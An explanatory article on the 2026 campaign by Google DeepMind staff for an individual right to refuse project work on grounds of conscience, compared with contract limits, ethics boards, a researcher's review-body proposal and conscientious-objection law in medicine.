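# The right of individual researchers to refuse project work at AI labs on grounds of conscience

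## What are AI lab staff asking for when they ask for a right to refuse?

Some employees of AI companies now use "a right to refuse" to mean an individual employee's enforceable right to decline a project on grounds of conscience without being penalised. The best-known demand for such a right comes from staff at Google DeepMind, the Google unit that builds the Gemini models. DeepMind is a frontier lab, meaning a company or part of one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. In May 2026, employees at its London headquarters asked Google to recognise two trade unions, mainly because they object to military uses of their work. Their union bid includes a demand for the right to abstain from projects that violate their "personal moral or ethical standards" (quoted in Weatherbed, 2026, *Google DeepMind workers are unionizing over AI military contracts*).

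A right to refuse would limit project assignment, the power to instruct a particular person to do particular work, which employers usually take for granted. A person who accepts a salaried job agrees in general terms to a kind of work, and the employer then assigns specific tasks, such as repairing part of the training code, running an evaluation, or joining the team that serves a certain customer. The employee has to comply within the limits of the contract and the law, and risks discipline or dismissal for refusing a lawful and reasonable instruction.

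Conscientious objection means refusing a required task because one believes that taking part would be morally wrong. Any employee can already do this. A sympathetic manager may even give the objector other work, but only as a favour that the next manager can withdraw. The DeepMind staff want an entitlement instead.

Most such objections rest on a belief about complicity, the moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. In a statement that Weatherbed reported, an unnamed DeepMind employee alleged that the company's models were already aiding what the employee called Israel's genocide of Palestinians, and argued that even purely administrative use makes it "cheaper, faster, and more efficient". Someone who accepts that argument has a reason to refuse work several steps removed from any battlefield, while a manager who rejects it sees an engineer turning down ordinary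 product work.

### Resigning, disclosing, petitioning and striking

Employees who dislike what their company does have other courses open to them, and people at Google have tried most of them.

A right to refuse would let staff decline work that conflicts with their conscience and keep their jobs. Without that option, some have resigned. Laura Nolan left Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage. Years later she told Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that today's AI staff, like her, had not expected to find themselves at a defence contractor. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop the company's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon and then quit. Turner (2026) explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he thought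 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, might listen if a few hard-to-replace people were ready to walk out.

A whistleblower discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger, and may well have done the work in question first. A DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork credits a customer-support worker at Google Cloud with revealing that the Israeli military used Gemini to analyse drone footage. The union's technology branch lists stronger protection for whistleblowers and the right to abstain as separate demands, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal*.

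Workers who sign a petition ask the company to change course, but their own duties stay the same. In 2024, according to TIME, nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter calling on Google to drop its contracts with military organisations.

Strikes are harder to tell apart from refusal, since both involve declining assigned work. The DeepMind campaigners have talked of "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving products such as the Gemini assistant. But a strike is a collective means of forcing a concession, and strikers need not have a moral objection to the task itself. An objector may be alone, and wants no part in the task even if the employer carries on with it. One DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that staff leverage had always worked by making controversial projects too costly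 to continue. That is an argument for striking, and much of the campaign relies on it. The personal right to refuse rests instead on the objector's wish not to take part, so it needs separate treatment even though the same people are asking for it.

### The campaign at Google DeepMind

The dispute began before the union drive. Staff protests in 2018 led Google to give up Project Maven. The company then published a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but dropped it in February 2025. The push to unionise began then, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by the magazine WIRED. The employee writing for ZNetwork also cites an earlier source of unease, Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract between Google and the Israeli government.

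At the end of April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini models on its classified networks for "any lawful purpose", or "any lawful government purpose" in Weatherbed's account. Under either wording, the only firm limit is that the use must be legal, and the law permits a lot. For example, legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that American authorities may buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance.

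The agreement says Google's technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons without adequate human supervision. The experts read this wording as placing no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, pointed out that Google must also remove any technical safeguard in the model that stops the government from doing something lawful. In an exchange with readers of the resignation essay, Turner also concluded that Google can neither veto a use nor quietly delay it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon was somewhat stronger on domestic surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of it and that other clauses might undo the protection.

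A Google spokesperson defended the deal to Gizmodo, saying the company was proud to support national security and citing logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance as examples of the work. The spokesperson repeated that Google opposes both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Six other companies signed comparable agreements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the "any lawful purpose" language, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged that label in court.

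Petitions had failed to stop Google from signing the classified deal. The Next Web reported that more than 580 Google employees, including 20 directors and vice presidents, had urged Pichai to refuse it, and that over 100 DeepMind employees had signed an internal letter opposing any use of their research for weapons development or autonomous targeting. Many staff did not know what the company was negotiating. One DeepMind researcher complained to Beatrice Nolan that management had never clearly told employees about the contract, and that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now be used to harm people, with too little oversight.

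On 5 May 2026 the campaigners wrote to management. Their formal request was for union recognition, meaning an employer's acceptance, voluntary or legally imposed, that a union bargains for a group of staff. They named the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite the Union as joint representatives of about 1,000 people and gave Google ten working days to answer. Three ethical demands accompanied the request:

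- The company should restore its abandoned commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools, and should end the use of its AI by the Israeli and US militaries.
- It should create an independent ethics oversight body.
- It should grant what the union, as quoted in Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, called "the individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds".

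The campaigners also asked for more conventional things, such as negotiations over uses of AI that affect workloads and job security.

In April, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition. Headlines at the time overstated this by announcing that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise. The staff as a whole had not voted on anything, as a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Beatrice Nolan. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) cites the result without giving a turnout or membership figure. The 98% is good evidence that the union's members were united, but it doesn't show whether they were a minority or a majority of the staff.

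On 19 May, Google declined voluntary recognition but offered to keep talking through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The offer allowed 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend by agreement. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) quotes the company as saying the unions had asked "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", a description that leaves out every ethical demand.

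The talks did not produce recognition, and on 12 November 2026 the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had passed the matter to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to employees on both sides of the question.

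Accounts of what happens next differ. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) wrote on 1 December of an "upcoming" union election among 1,200 London employees, and the organisers she interviewed hope for a turnout above half. Bot Mutiny's summary of the WIRED report is more cautious, saying that the unions have asked the Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they have enough support to trigger a ballot, and that staff expect one in the coming months. This fits the procedure better. According to the committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026), it first decides whether an application may proceed and then, if the parties cannot agree, which group of employees the union would bargain for. It accepts most applications at the first stage, so the organisers have reason for confidence.

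Even if the Central Arbitration Committee accepts an application, the union may not win recognition, and the process can be slow. The CWU applied in May 2025 for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and more than a year later the committee ruled against it (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). Neither Steinhorn nor Bot Mutiny reports that the committee has accepted the DeepMind application or gives a date for a ballot. In early December 2026, the application was therefore still pending, and DeepMind's London staff had neither a recognised union nor a right to refuse.

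### What the wording leaves open

Steinhorn reports that the organisers want to write the right into a collective agreement, although management's legal position is that a recognised union could not bargain over which contracts and technologies people work on. The organisers have not published a draft clause so far, and the wording of their demand varies. The version Weatherbed quotes refers to "personal moral or ethical standards". In its press release of 20 May, the CWU asks for a "right of moral refusal for employees to undertake certain projects". In the ZNetwork essay, members want to "step away" from work that violates their personal morals.

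These requests differ slightly. "Certain projects" suggests a list that the two sides could negotiate, and the organisers who spoke to Steinhorn did have particular things in mind: technology that lets militaries automate killing, or that helps governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. "Personal" standards suggest that each researcher would decide what to refuse. On that reading, one could decline military work, another could object to automating other people's jobs, and a third could refuse to make models more capable because they think doing so is reckless. The last objection is plausible, since a DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI staff in the United States worry more about the technology's risk to humanity's existence than about contracts with war departments. A right based on personal conscience would have to cover objections that the London campaigners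 do not share, including those of employees who support the Pentagon deal but object to something else.

None of the versions specifies who would decide whether an objection qualifies. If the employee's own word is final, the company has no way to tell a moral objection from a dislike of tedious work. If a line manager decides, employees have only a right to ask. The ethics body that the campaigners also want could hear such cases, but they have not publicly proposed giving it that job. Nor have they specified whether the test would be the objector's sincerity or whether the project is in fact wrong. The word "personal" suggests sincerity, since a person can sincerely hold a standard that everyone else thinks is mistaken.

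A right to "abstain" presumably protects the objector from dismissal. It is less clear whether it also rules out a transfer to a duller team, a smaller bonus or a stalled promotion, or what happens if the employer has no other suitable work to offer. Staff have reason to want this spelled out. Weatherbed notes that Google fired more than 50 people in 2024 in response to a protest over its ties to the Israeli government. Those employees were protesting rather than declining an assignment, but the distinction may not reassure a colleague who is considering a refusal.

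A right to refuse also raises the question of whether objectors may say why they refused. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who took part in the union effort and then resigned over military contracts, made public an employment agreement that barred staff for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now looking to amend those clauses retroactively. Under the old terms, an employee who kept their job after refusing a project could still have breached their contract by telling an outsider why.

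## How does a personal right to refuse differ from demands about contracts or ethics boards?

Of the three ethical demands in the DeepMind campaigners' letter, only the right to refuse limits what a manager can tell an individual employee to do. The demand that Google restore its weapons pledge and end military use of its AI is a contract demand, meaning one that would stop the company from selling to a customer or permitting a use. The third demand is for an oversight body, which would be an ethics board that reviews projects or contracts for the whole company and has either advisory or binding power. Google could grant any one of these demands and reject the other two.

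| | Right to refuse | Contract demand | Ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The individual employee | Management, or a rule it has already adopted | The board's members, though management has the last word if the board only advises |
| Whose conduct changes | The objector's | The company's, and sometimes the customer's | The company's |
| Test | Whether the objector sincerely believes the work is wrong | Whether a customer or use falls under the ban | Whether the project is acceptable on its merits |
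| Who has to comply | The employer, in its dealings with that employee | The company, plus the customer if the contract terms are enforceable | Management, if the board has binding power |
| Does the project stop? | Only if nobody else can do the work | The company's part in it stops | Only if the board can block it or management takes its advice |
| How it can fail | The employee never learns what the work is for, or refuses and pays with a stalled career | Management drops the ban, or cannot see what the customer does | The board rarely meets, lacks information, or loses the argument with management |

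Suppose an army hires Google to translate intercepted messages, and a manager asks an engineer to adapt Gemini for the job. With a right to refuse, an engineer who believes all military work is wrong can decline, even if nobody else shares that belief. A colleague takes over, and the army still gets its translations.

Under a ban on selling surveillance tools, management has to decide whether this job counts as surveillance. If it does, Google turns down the contract, and engineers who would gladly have done the work can't. An ethics board would review the same contract and might approve it with conditions. An engineer who still objected would then have to do the work or resign.

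The example assumes that an employee may refuse if the objection is sincere, as the campaigners' wording suggests. If the objection instead had to be judged correct, the employee would first have to persuade somebody that the project was wrong, and whoever agreed would have little reason to let a colleague continue it.

Employees can get their company to drop a contract without ending the project they object to. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and Google gave up the work. The Pentagon continued the project without Google, and Computer Weekly notes reports that Maven has since helped with targeting in the Iran war.

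DeepMind staff have previously demanded contract limits and a governance body without asking for a personal right to refuse work. In a 2024 letter described by TIME, they asked the lab's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were Google Cloud customers, cut off military users, and create a governance body to prevent such use in future. Three months later, Google had done none of this, according to four people TIME interviewed.

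DeepMind already had versions of both protections. When Google bought the lab in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that its technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. They also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used the technology, but the board met only once.

A personal right could also stand alone. A company that sells freely to armies can still let a pacifist work on something else.

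### Resignations that a right to refuse would not have prevented

Several people who left AI companies in 2026 objected to their employers' military contracts rather than to their own assignments. Sofia Liguori, whom Biddle interviewed for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. Her team looked for beneficial uses of AI, and no manager had asked her to build anything for an army.

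She objected to Google's contracts with the Israeli and US governments. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues, asking how they could do "AI for good" without even talking about Project Nimbus. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that a senior manager turned down her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says that moderators deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language. After news of the Pentagon agreement broke in April 2026, she stopped working by combining sick leave with holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

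A right to decline assignments would not have helped Liguori much. The usual remedy for an objector is an accommodation, a change in duties that lets an employee keep both their job and their belief. Liguori already had the kind of job an accommodation might have led to. But she had come to describe her project as "building the nice face of the devil", which suggests she thought benign work made the company look better than it was. One could stretch a right of conscience to cover that objection, but the same objection would apply to every other job at Google, so there would be nowhere to transfer her.

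Ending the military contracts would have addressed more of her complaint, but perhaps not all of it, because in her resignation letter she also called the race to deploy agentic AI (systems that act with some independence) a "net evil" in today's society.

René Mayrhofer, a Google director responsible for Android platform security, also resigned over the Pentagon agreement. TechRadar reports that he told colleagues the decision had become "unavoidable" once Google allowed its models to be used for classified work. Phone security has little to do with that work, so a transfer would probably not have helped him either.

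Other people who left wanted better oversight. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who quit DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google's governance was too weak for it to deploy AI responsibly in military and classified settings, or to build superintelligence safely later. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the BBC's interviews, adds that Kirsch thought Google knew little about how the Pentagon would deploy its models. A strong ethics board, with contract terms that gave it information, would address this complaint much better than a personal exemption.

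Caitlin Kalinowski's complaint when she left OpenAI in March was even more clearly about process. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines "that deserved more deliberation than they got" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI replied that its Pentagon agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A board that examined the agreement beforehand might have satisfied Kalinowski even if it had approved the deal.

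These cases are a skewed sample, however, because someone who objects only to their own assignment may be able to transfer quietly, and journalists are unlikely to hear about it. The resignations show that a right to refuse would not address an important kind of objection, but they can't be used to estimate how many current employees such a right would help.

### Turner's framework

Before resigning from DeepMind, Alex Turner tried to combine contract limits with a board in a 25-page proposal, published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner, 2026). It sets two standards for how military, intelligence, police and immigration agencies may use a company's AI.

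Under the first standard, which concerns force, the company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable, accountable person controls each attack and forms an independent judgment. If the software produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate properly, the system fails the standard even if a human is nominally in charge. Turner exempts defences against incoming munitions, as well as logistics and research that involves no live targets.

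Under the second standard, an agency may not use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people unless it has already identified them, based on specific facts, as subjects of an investigation. Data bought from commercial brokers counts as bulk data. A judge would also have to approve individual analysis of American citizens and residents, and of anyone on US soil. Turner allows some wider uses in war zones, such as analysis meant to help soldiers distinguish combatants from civilians.

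A seven-member Review Body would compare contracts with these standards. Four members would come from AI research, two from the company's public-sector business and one from outside research and engineering, for example a lawyer specialising in armed conflict. The company's Chief Scientist would appoint them to staggered two-year terms. The two members from the public-sector business would have to step aside when the body reviewed their own teams' deals. Every member would get at least a fifth of their working time for the role.

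Turner wanted the review to be quick enough that the sales staff could live with it:

- If a contract might involve targeting or profiling, the body reviews it before the company signs. It has ten business days from receiving complete documents and can take ten more. If it issues neither a hold nor an adverse finding in that time, the contract may proceed.
- The company can sign other contracts immediately, and the body reviews them within 15 business days.
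- For existing contracts that breach a standard, the company has 30 days to remedy targeting violations, 90 days for profiling people in the United States, and 365 days for everything else.

The Review Body could not normally block a contract. If it found a breach, the company would have to pause until the Chief Scientist or chief executive either began to correct the problem or explained in writing why the company would go ahead anyway. The body could then maintain its objection. A vote of six members, or five if the dispute involved the use of force, would send it to a committee of the company's board of directors, which would not have to act.

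Turner relies on disclosure to make executives take this advice seriously. Everyone who develops, deploys or supports the relevant AI would receive an annual report stating how many breaches were found and how many times leadership had overridden a finding. The underlying reasons would stay confidential. Management could not dissolve the body or cut its budget without giving those employees 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to prevent a repeat of what happened at Google, which had weakened its AI principles with little publicity.

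The body's only binding power would be over the equipment for monitoring customers and suspending their access, which the company could not remove without the body's approval. High-risk uses would have to run on systems that the company could still monitor and suspend within 72 hours. On isolated military networks, customers would get only narrow models for tasks such as translation, with other abilities removed as far as possible. This part of the proposal addresses a basic weakness of contract limits, which is that a company cannot enforce a rule on a customer it cannot observe.

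The proposal also contains a small personal right to refuse. An employee assigned to a government deployment could ask whether it complied with the standards and would get an answer within ten business days, without their managers finding out. If the answer was that leadership had overridden an adverse finding, the company could not require the employee to keep working on that deployment as a condition of employment. It also could not hold a request for reassignment against them in a performance review.

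This right differs from what the London campaigners want because it depends on the Review Body finding a breach, not on the employee's own beliefs. A pacifist assigned to military logistics would have no protection, since Turner permits logistics, and Liguori could not have used the clause because she had no such assignment. It may also do little for researchers who train the underlying model but never join a deployment. Still, it gives staff reliable information about what they are working on, which the campaigners' published wording does not.

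Google adopted none of the proposal. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but that no evaluation came back before Google signed the Pentagon agreement. Even if Google had adopted the proposal, the chief executive could have overruled the Review Body and signed, though employees would have learnt of the override.

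In a passage that Turner quotes from a book about DeepMind, Hassabis predicts that an ethics board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". He prefers to build trust with Google's leaders and take part in their decisions. Turner accepts the point about boards but replies that an executive in that position faces the same pressure, with less transparency and more to lose personally. The terms of the Pentagon agreement support Turner's argument, though nobody outside the negotiations can know whether Google would have accepted worse terms without Hassabis there.

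### A check that worked and a promise that did not last

Google sometimes turns down military work after an internal review. In early 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Its proposal was among the successful ones, but on 11 February it told the government it was withdrawing. According to internal records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), the decision followed an ethics review.

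Google's official explanation was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson also said that the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Based on the records, the review probably mattered, but the public evidence does not show that it was decisive. The contest continued without Google, and BGR names xAI, Palantir and OpenAI among the other companies that had advanced.

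About ten weeks after leaving the contest, Google signed the classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* covers both decisions, which look inconsistent at first. One likely reason for the different outcomes is that reviewers can judge a voice-controlled drone swarm from its description, but have much less to judge in a licence to use a general-purpose model for anything legal. Turner similarly asks how Google can weigh a deal's benefits against its harms without knowing what the customer will do. 王 reports that Google told the BBC it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles.

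Those principles used to be stricter. In 2018, after the Maven protests, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not develop or deploy. A letter to Pichai from three US senators, which the Office of Senator Markey (2025) published, quotes all four:

- technologies likely to cause "overall harm"
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to do so
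- surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. The senators complained that the accompanying blog post did not mention the removal and offered only vague language about pursuing AI "responsibly". Hassabis, who co-wrote the post, later told an interviewer that the principles had not changed, because the company had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That was true of part of the old text. TIME had pointed out in 2024 that the principles let Google build potentially harmful technology if it judged the benefits large enough, and did not rule out military customers. But the weapons exclusion that Google dropped had been a flat prohibition.

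The old wording would not necessarily have stopped the 2026 agreement either. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so Google could have argued that causing injury was not its "principal purpose". The campaigners' separate demand to end use by the Israeli and US militaries would apply whatever the model's purpose.

Other companies' limits could disappear in much the same way. Tech Policy Press warns that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance, and notes that the company has already weakened its voluntary safety policy. Limits written into a government contract are harder for one side to withdraw but may be difficult to enforce. According to Lawfare, many of the Pentagon's AI deals appear to use a type of agreement that falls outside the main federal contracting rules. Under such an agreement, the parties have only the safeguards and dispute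 procedures they negotiated.

### Would a personal right outlast a change of policy?

If Google had put a right to refuse in its AI principles in 2018, management could have deleted it in 2025, when it removed other commitments. A clause in each person's employment contract would be harder to remove, because an employer generally needs an employee's agreement to change the terms. Even then, Google could leave the clause out of new contracts, and the share of staff who had it would shrink as people left.

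The London organisers want a collective agreement that would give the union a say in any later change. A right written into it would probably last longer than a published principle, but the campaigners would first have to overcome management's objection to bargaining over such matters at all.

A right that did survive would be most useful after a company reverses a policy against weapons work, as happened in 2025, because nobody there needs permission to decline such work while the policy is in force. The right would let existing staff stay out of the new work, but it would do nothing for the people the weapons are used against.

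The employees would also have to find out that the policy had changed and that their own work was affected. This has become harder at Google. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that the company responded to the Maven protests by cracking down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. An engineer who believes she is improving a translation feature can't refuse to help an intelligence agency if nobody tells her the agency is the customer.

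### When do many refusals amount to a veto?

When one person refuses to work on a project, the employer still decides what happens to it, unless it can no longer find enough people able and willing to do the work. The number of objectors matters less than how hard they are to replace. Turner thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers resigned, but that ten hard-to-replace people might be enough, or even one, if it was Jeff Dean, Google's Chief Scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon. Google still signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Dean stayed at the company.

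Turner also explains why a larger group might not have held together. Management could have offered the most senior members large retention bonuses, and once a few had accepted, the others would have doubted that leaving would achieve anything. A right to refuse would make this tactic less effective, since people could withhold their work on one project without giving up their salaries. That would make it easier to join a collective refusal, which is a good reason for campaigners to want the right and for Google to resist it.

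DeepMind's London staff may be unusually well placed to use such a right. The people Steinhorn interviewed said the researchers have scarce skills and the company worries about losing them. Liguori told her systems like Gemini need continuous maintenance and that their makers "cannot afford strikes".

Whether refusals can stop a project also depends on the kind of project. The drone contest required new technology, so Google could not have continued if everyone qualified to build it had declined. The Pentagon agreement gives the military access to models that already exist. Google has also agreed to help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request, but a few willing engineers could presumably do that. Refusals could stop the agreement only if they spread to the development of Gemini itself, work that also serves ordinary customers.

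It would then matter what the staff were asking for. If 200 researchers each concluded that they could not in conscience improve Gemini, their refusals might halt the work even though none of them had claimed a veto. If they agreed to stop together until Google cancelled the contract, they would be on strike, and a right meant to protect individual conscience would be a poor basis for their claim.

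## How does medicine handle conscientious refusal?

Doctors, nurses and midwives in many countries have a legal right to refuse certain work on grounds of conscience. Most of these rights date from the legalisation of abortion in the 1960s and 1970s, when legislators wanted to let objecting staff keep their jobs. Courts and ethicists have since spent decades on questions that the DeepMind campaigners' wording leaves open, such as which tasks an objector may refuse and who bears the burden of a refusal.

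### The American statutes

Congress passed the first of the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church, in 1973, a few months after the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion (a ruling it has since overturned). The amendments are now in the U.S. Code section titled *Sterilization or abortion*.

The original amendments apply to organisations that receive money under certain federal health programmes. These organisations may not discriminate in employment, promotion or dismissal against health workers who refuse on religious or moral grounds to help with an abortion or sterilisation, or against those who have lawfully helped with one. A Catholic hospital that receives this money can therefore ban abortions on its premises, but it can't dismiss a doctor for lawfully performing one elsewhere.

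Congress extended the protection to research in 1974. An organisation with a biomedical or behavioural research grant from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) may not discriminate against health care personnel for performing, or conscientiously refusing, "any lawful health service or research activity". Under a separate provision, no individual has to assist with any part of an HHS-funded health or research programme if doing so would violate their beliefs. That provision isn't limited to abortion or to clinicians, so on its wording a statistician could refuse to run one analysis in an HHS-funded study. But the protection depends on HHS funding, so it would not cover an engineer adapting Gemini under a Pentagon contract.

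The Church Amendments protect objectors broadly, with no emergency exception, no duty to refer the patient, and no exemption for employers who can't manage without the objector. But they provide no remedy for violations. In 2010 a federal appeals court held, in *Cenzon-DeCarlo v. Mount Sinai Hospital*, that a nurse who said her hospital had forced her to assist with an abortion could not sue under the employment provision. An objector in that position has to rely on the government to act against the employer.

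### The British statutes

Section 4 of the *Abortion Act 1967*, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, frees anyone with a conscientious objection from any duty "to participate in any treatment authorised by this Act". An employment contract cannot override this. The objection need not be religious, but the objector has to prove in court that they hold it. In Scotland, a statement on oath is enough proof.

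The right to refuse does not apply in an emergency. Staff whose duties include such care must still take part in treatment necessary to save a pregnant woman's life or to prevent grave permanent injury to her physical or mental health.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which regulates fertility treatment and research on human embryos, contains a similar clause. Under section 38, a person with a conscientious objection has no duty to participate in "any activity governed by this Act". A scientist can therefore refuse to work on embryo research even if the laboratory has a licence for it. The objector again bears the burden of proof, with the same concession for oaths in Scotland. Section 38 has no emergency exception, presumably because a refusal in a fertility clinic or embryo laboratory rarely puts anyone's life at risk.

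### What counts as participating?

Barbara Janaway, a Roman Catholic, was a secretary and receptionist at a health centre in Salford. The local health authority dismissed her for misconduct after she refused to type letters referring patients for abortions, according to a BMJ news report excerpted in the Protection of Conscience Project's *Periodicals & Papers*. Janaway argued that "participate" should be read as broadly as in criminal law, where an accessory to a crime also participates in it.

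In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected her argument. Lord Keith read "participate" in its ordinary sense of actually taking part in the hospital treatment, according to a case summary, *Janaway v Salford Area Health Authority*. He also pointed out that Parliament could have exempted people from participating "in anything authorised by this Act" instead of "in any treatment", as the law article *Conscientious Objection in Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan and Others* recounts. Section 38, which Parliament passed two years later, is much closer to the broader phrase, but the objector still has to show that the task amounts to participating.

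The next major case involved two people much closer to the patient, Mary Doogan and Concepta Wood, senior Catholic midwives who coordinated the labour ward at the Southern General Hospital in Glasgow. Both had declared their objection to abortion when they joined the ward, in 1988 and 1992, and for years colleagues had taken over the tasks they objected to. Then the health board reorganised its maternity services, and they feared more abortions would take place on their ward. The ward handled just under 60 a year, compared with about 6,000 births at the hospital. They asked not to have to delegate to, supervise or support the staff caring for those patients, because they believed any involvement would make them accomplices, but the board refused.

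A Scottish appeal court sided with the midwives in 2013. It reasoned that Parliament had created the right out of respect for people's moral convictions, so the right should cover any involvement in the treatment. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan and another* (2014).

Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, interpreted "treatment" broadly, as running from the first dose of the drugs to the delivery and including pain relief and other care during labour. But she held that only people with a "hands-on" role participate in it. She doubted that Parliament had in mind the managers who organise an abortion service or the ward's caterers and cleaners, and she thought the midwives' supervisory work was closer to those roles.

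Hale then went through an agreed list of 13 tasks. Some of the resulting distinctions are fine ones:

| A coordinator with an objection may refuse to | She must still |
|---|---|
| Advise on whether to give a particular patient another round of drugs | Give midwives general guidance and support |
| Take over a patient's care during a midwife's break | Make sure that the midwife gets a break |
| Help with a forceps delivery | Page an anaesthetist |
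| Judge for herself whether a patient's progress is abnormal | Pass on the treating midwife's judgment |
| Provide direct care, except in a grave emergency | Take the booking and allocate a midwife |

The midwives sincerely believed that allocating staff made them complicit, but the judges held that section 4 did not cover that task. British law therefore lets objectors decide by conscience whether the treatment is wrong, but not which tasks are too close to it. The DeepMind campaigners refer to "personal" standards, which would let the employee decide both.

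Two lawyers cited in the article on Doogan have criticised this approach. Charles Foster complained after Janaway that treating a doctor's referral like a secretary's typing reduces a professional act to administration, even though the referral starts the process that leads to treatment. Neil Addison argued that the Supreme Court should have considered whether the employer could reasonably have accommodated the midwives.

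Hale said the midwives could still argue under equality or human rights law that the health board should have adjusted their jobs, though she thought an employment tribunal was better placed to judge what was practicable. She also noted that section 4 does not cover the doctors who certify that an abortion is lawful, but that in practice NHS contracts let them object. An employer can therefore agree to a wider right than the statute requires, and a union can ask for one.

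### The duty to refer

British objectors also have an obligation to the patient. Hale wrote that they must refer the case to a professional who does not share their objection, because anyone who has taken on a patient's care needs a good reason not to provide it and cannot just leave the patient without help. The court in *Barr v Matthews* (1999) had already said that a doctor who objects should refer the patient immediately once abortion becomes an option. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a government minister, applied the reasoning in Janaway to family doctors, saying that the statute did not excuse them from giving advice or taking the preparatory steps (Hansard, 2002).

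Some objectors find the duty to refer patients almost as bad as performing the procedure. If Doogan was right that booking a patient in would make her an accomplice, then finding the patient another midwife would too. The duty protects patients by overriding some objectors' beliefs about complicity.

### Should doctors have a right to refuse at all?

Some ethicists think that the law already gives doctors too much freedom to refuse. Their case runs roughly as follows:

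1. Patients are entitled to care that is legal, beneficial and accepted by the medical profession.
2. Doctors freely chose a profession whose duties include providing that care.
3. When a doctor refuses, patients or colleagues pay for it.
4. A doctor who cannot accept those duties should therefore choose a specialty where the conflict doesn't arise, or leave medicine.

In *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006), the ethicist Julian Savulescu argues that the law and the fair use of limited resources should determine what care patients receive, whichever doctor they see. If patients have to look for a willing doctor, those who know least about their entitlements are the most likely to miss out. Savulescu would still tolerate objectors as long as the service remained good, efficient and equally available.

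In *Physicians, Not Conscripts* (2017), Ronit Stahl and Ezekiel Emanuel contrast doctors with conscripted soldiers. Conscripts never agreed to fight, and those who objected often had to do some other form of service. Doctors chose their profession, yet conscience laws let them object without giving anything up. Stahl and Emanuel would allow doctors to refuse treatments that the profession still disputes, but not those it has accepted.

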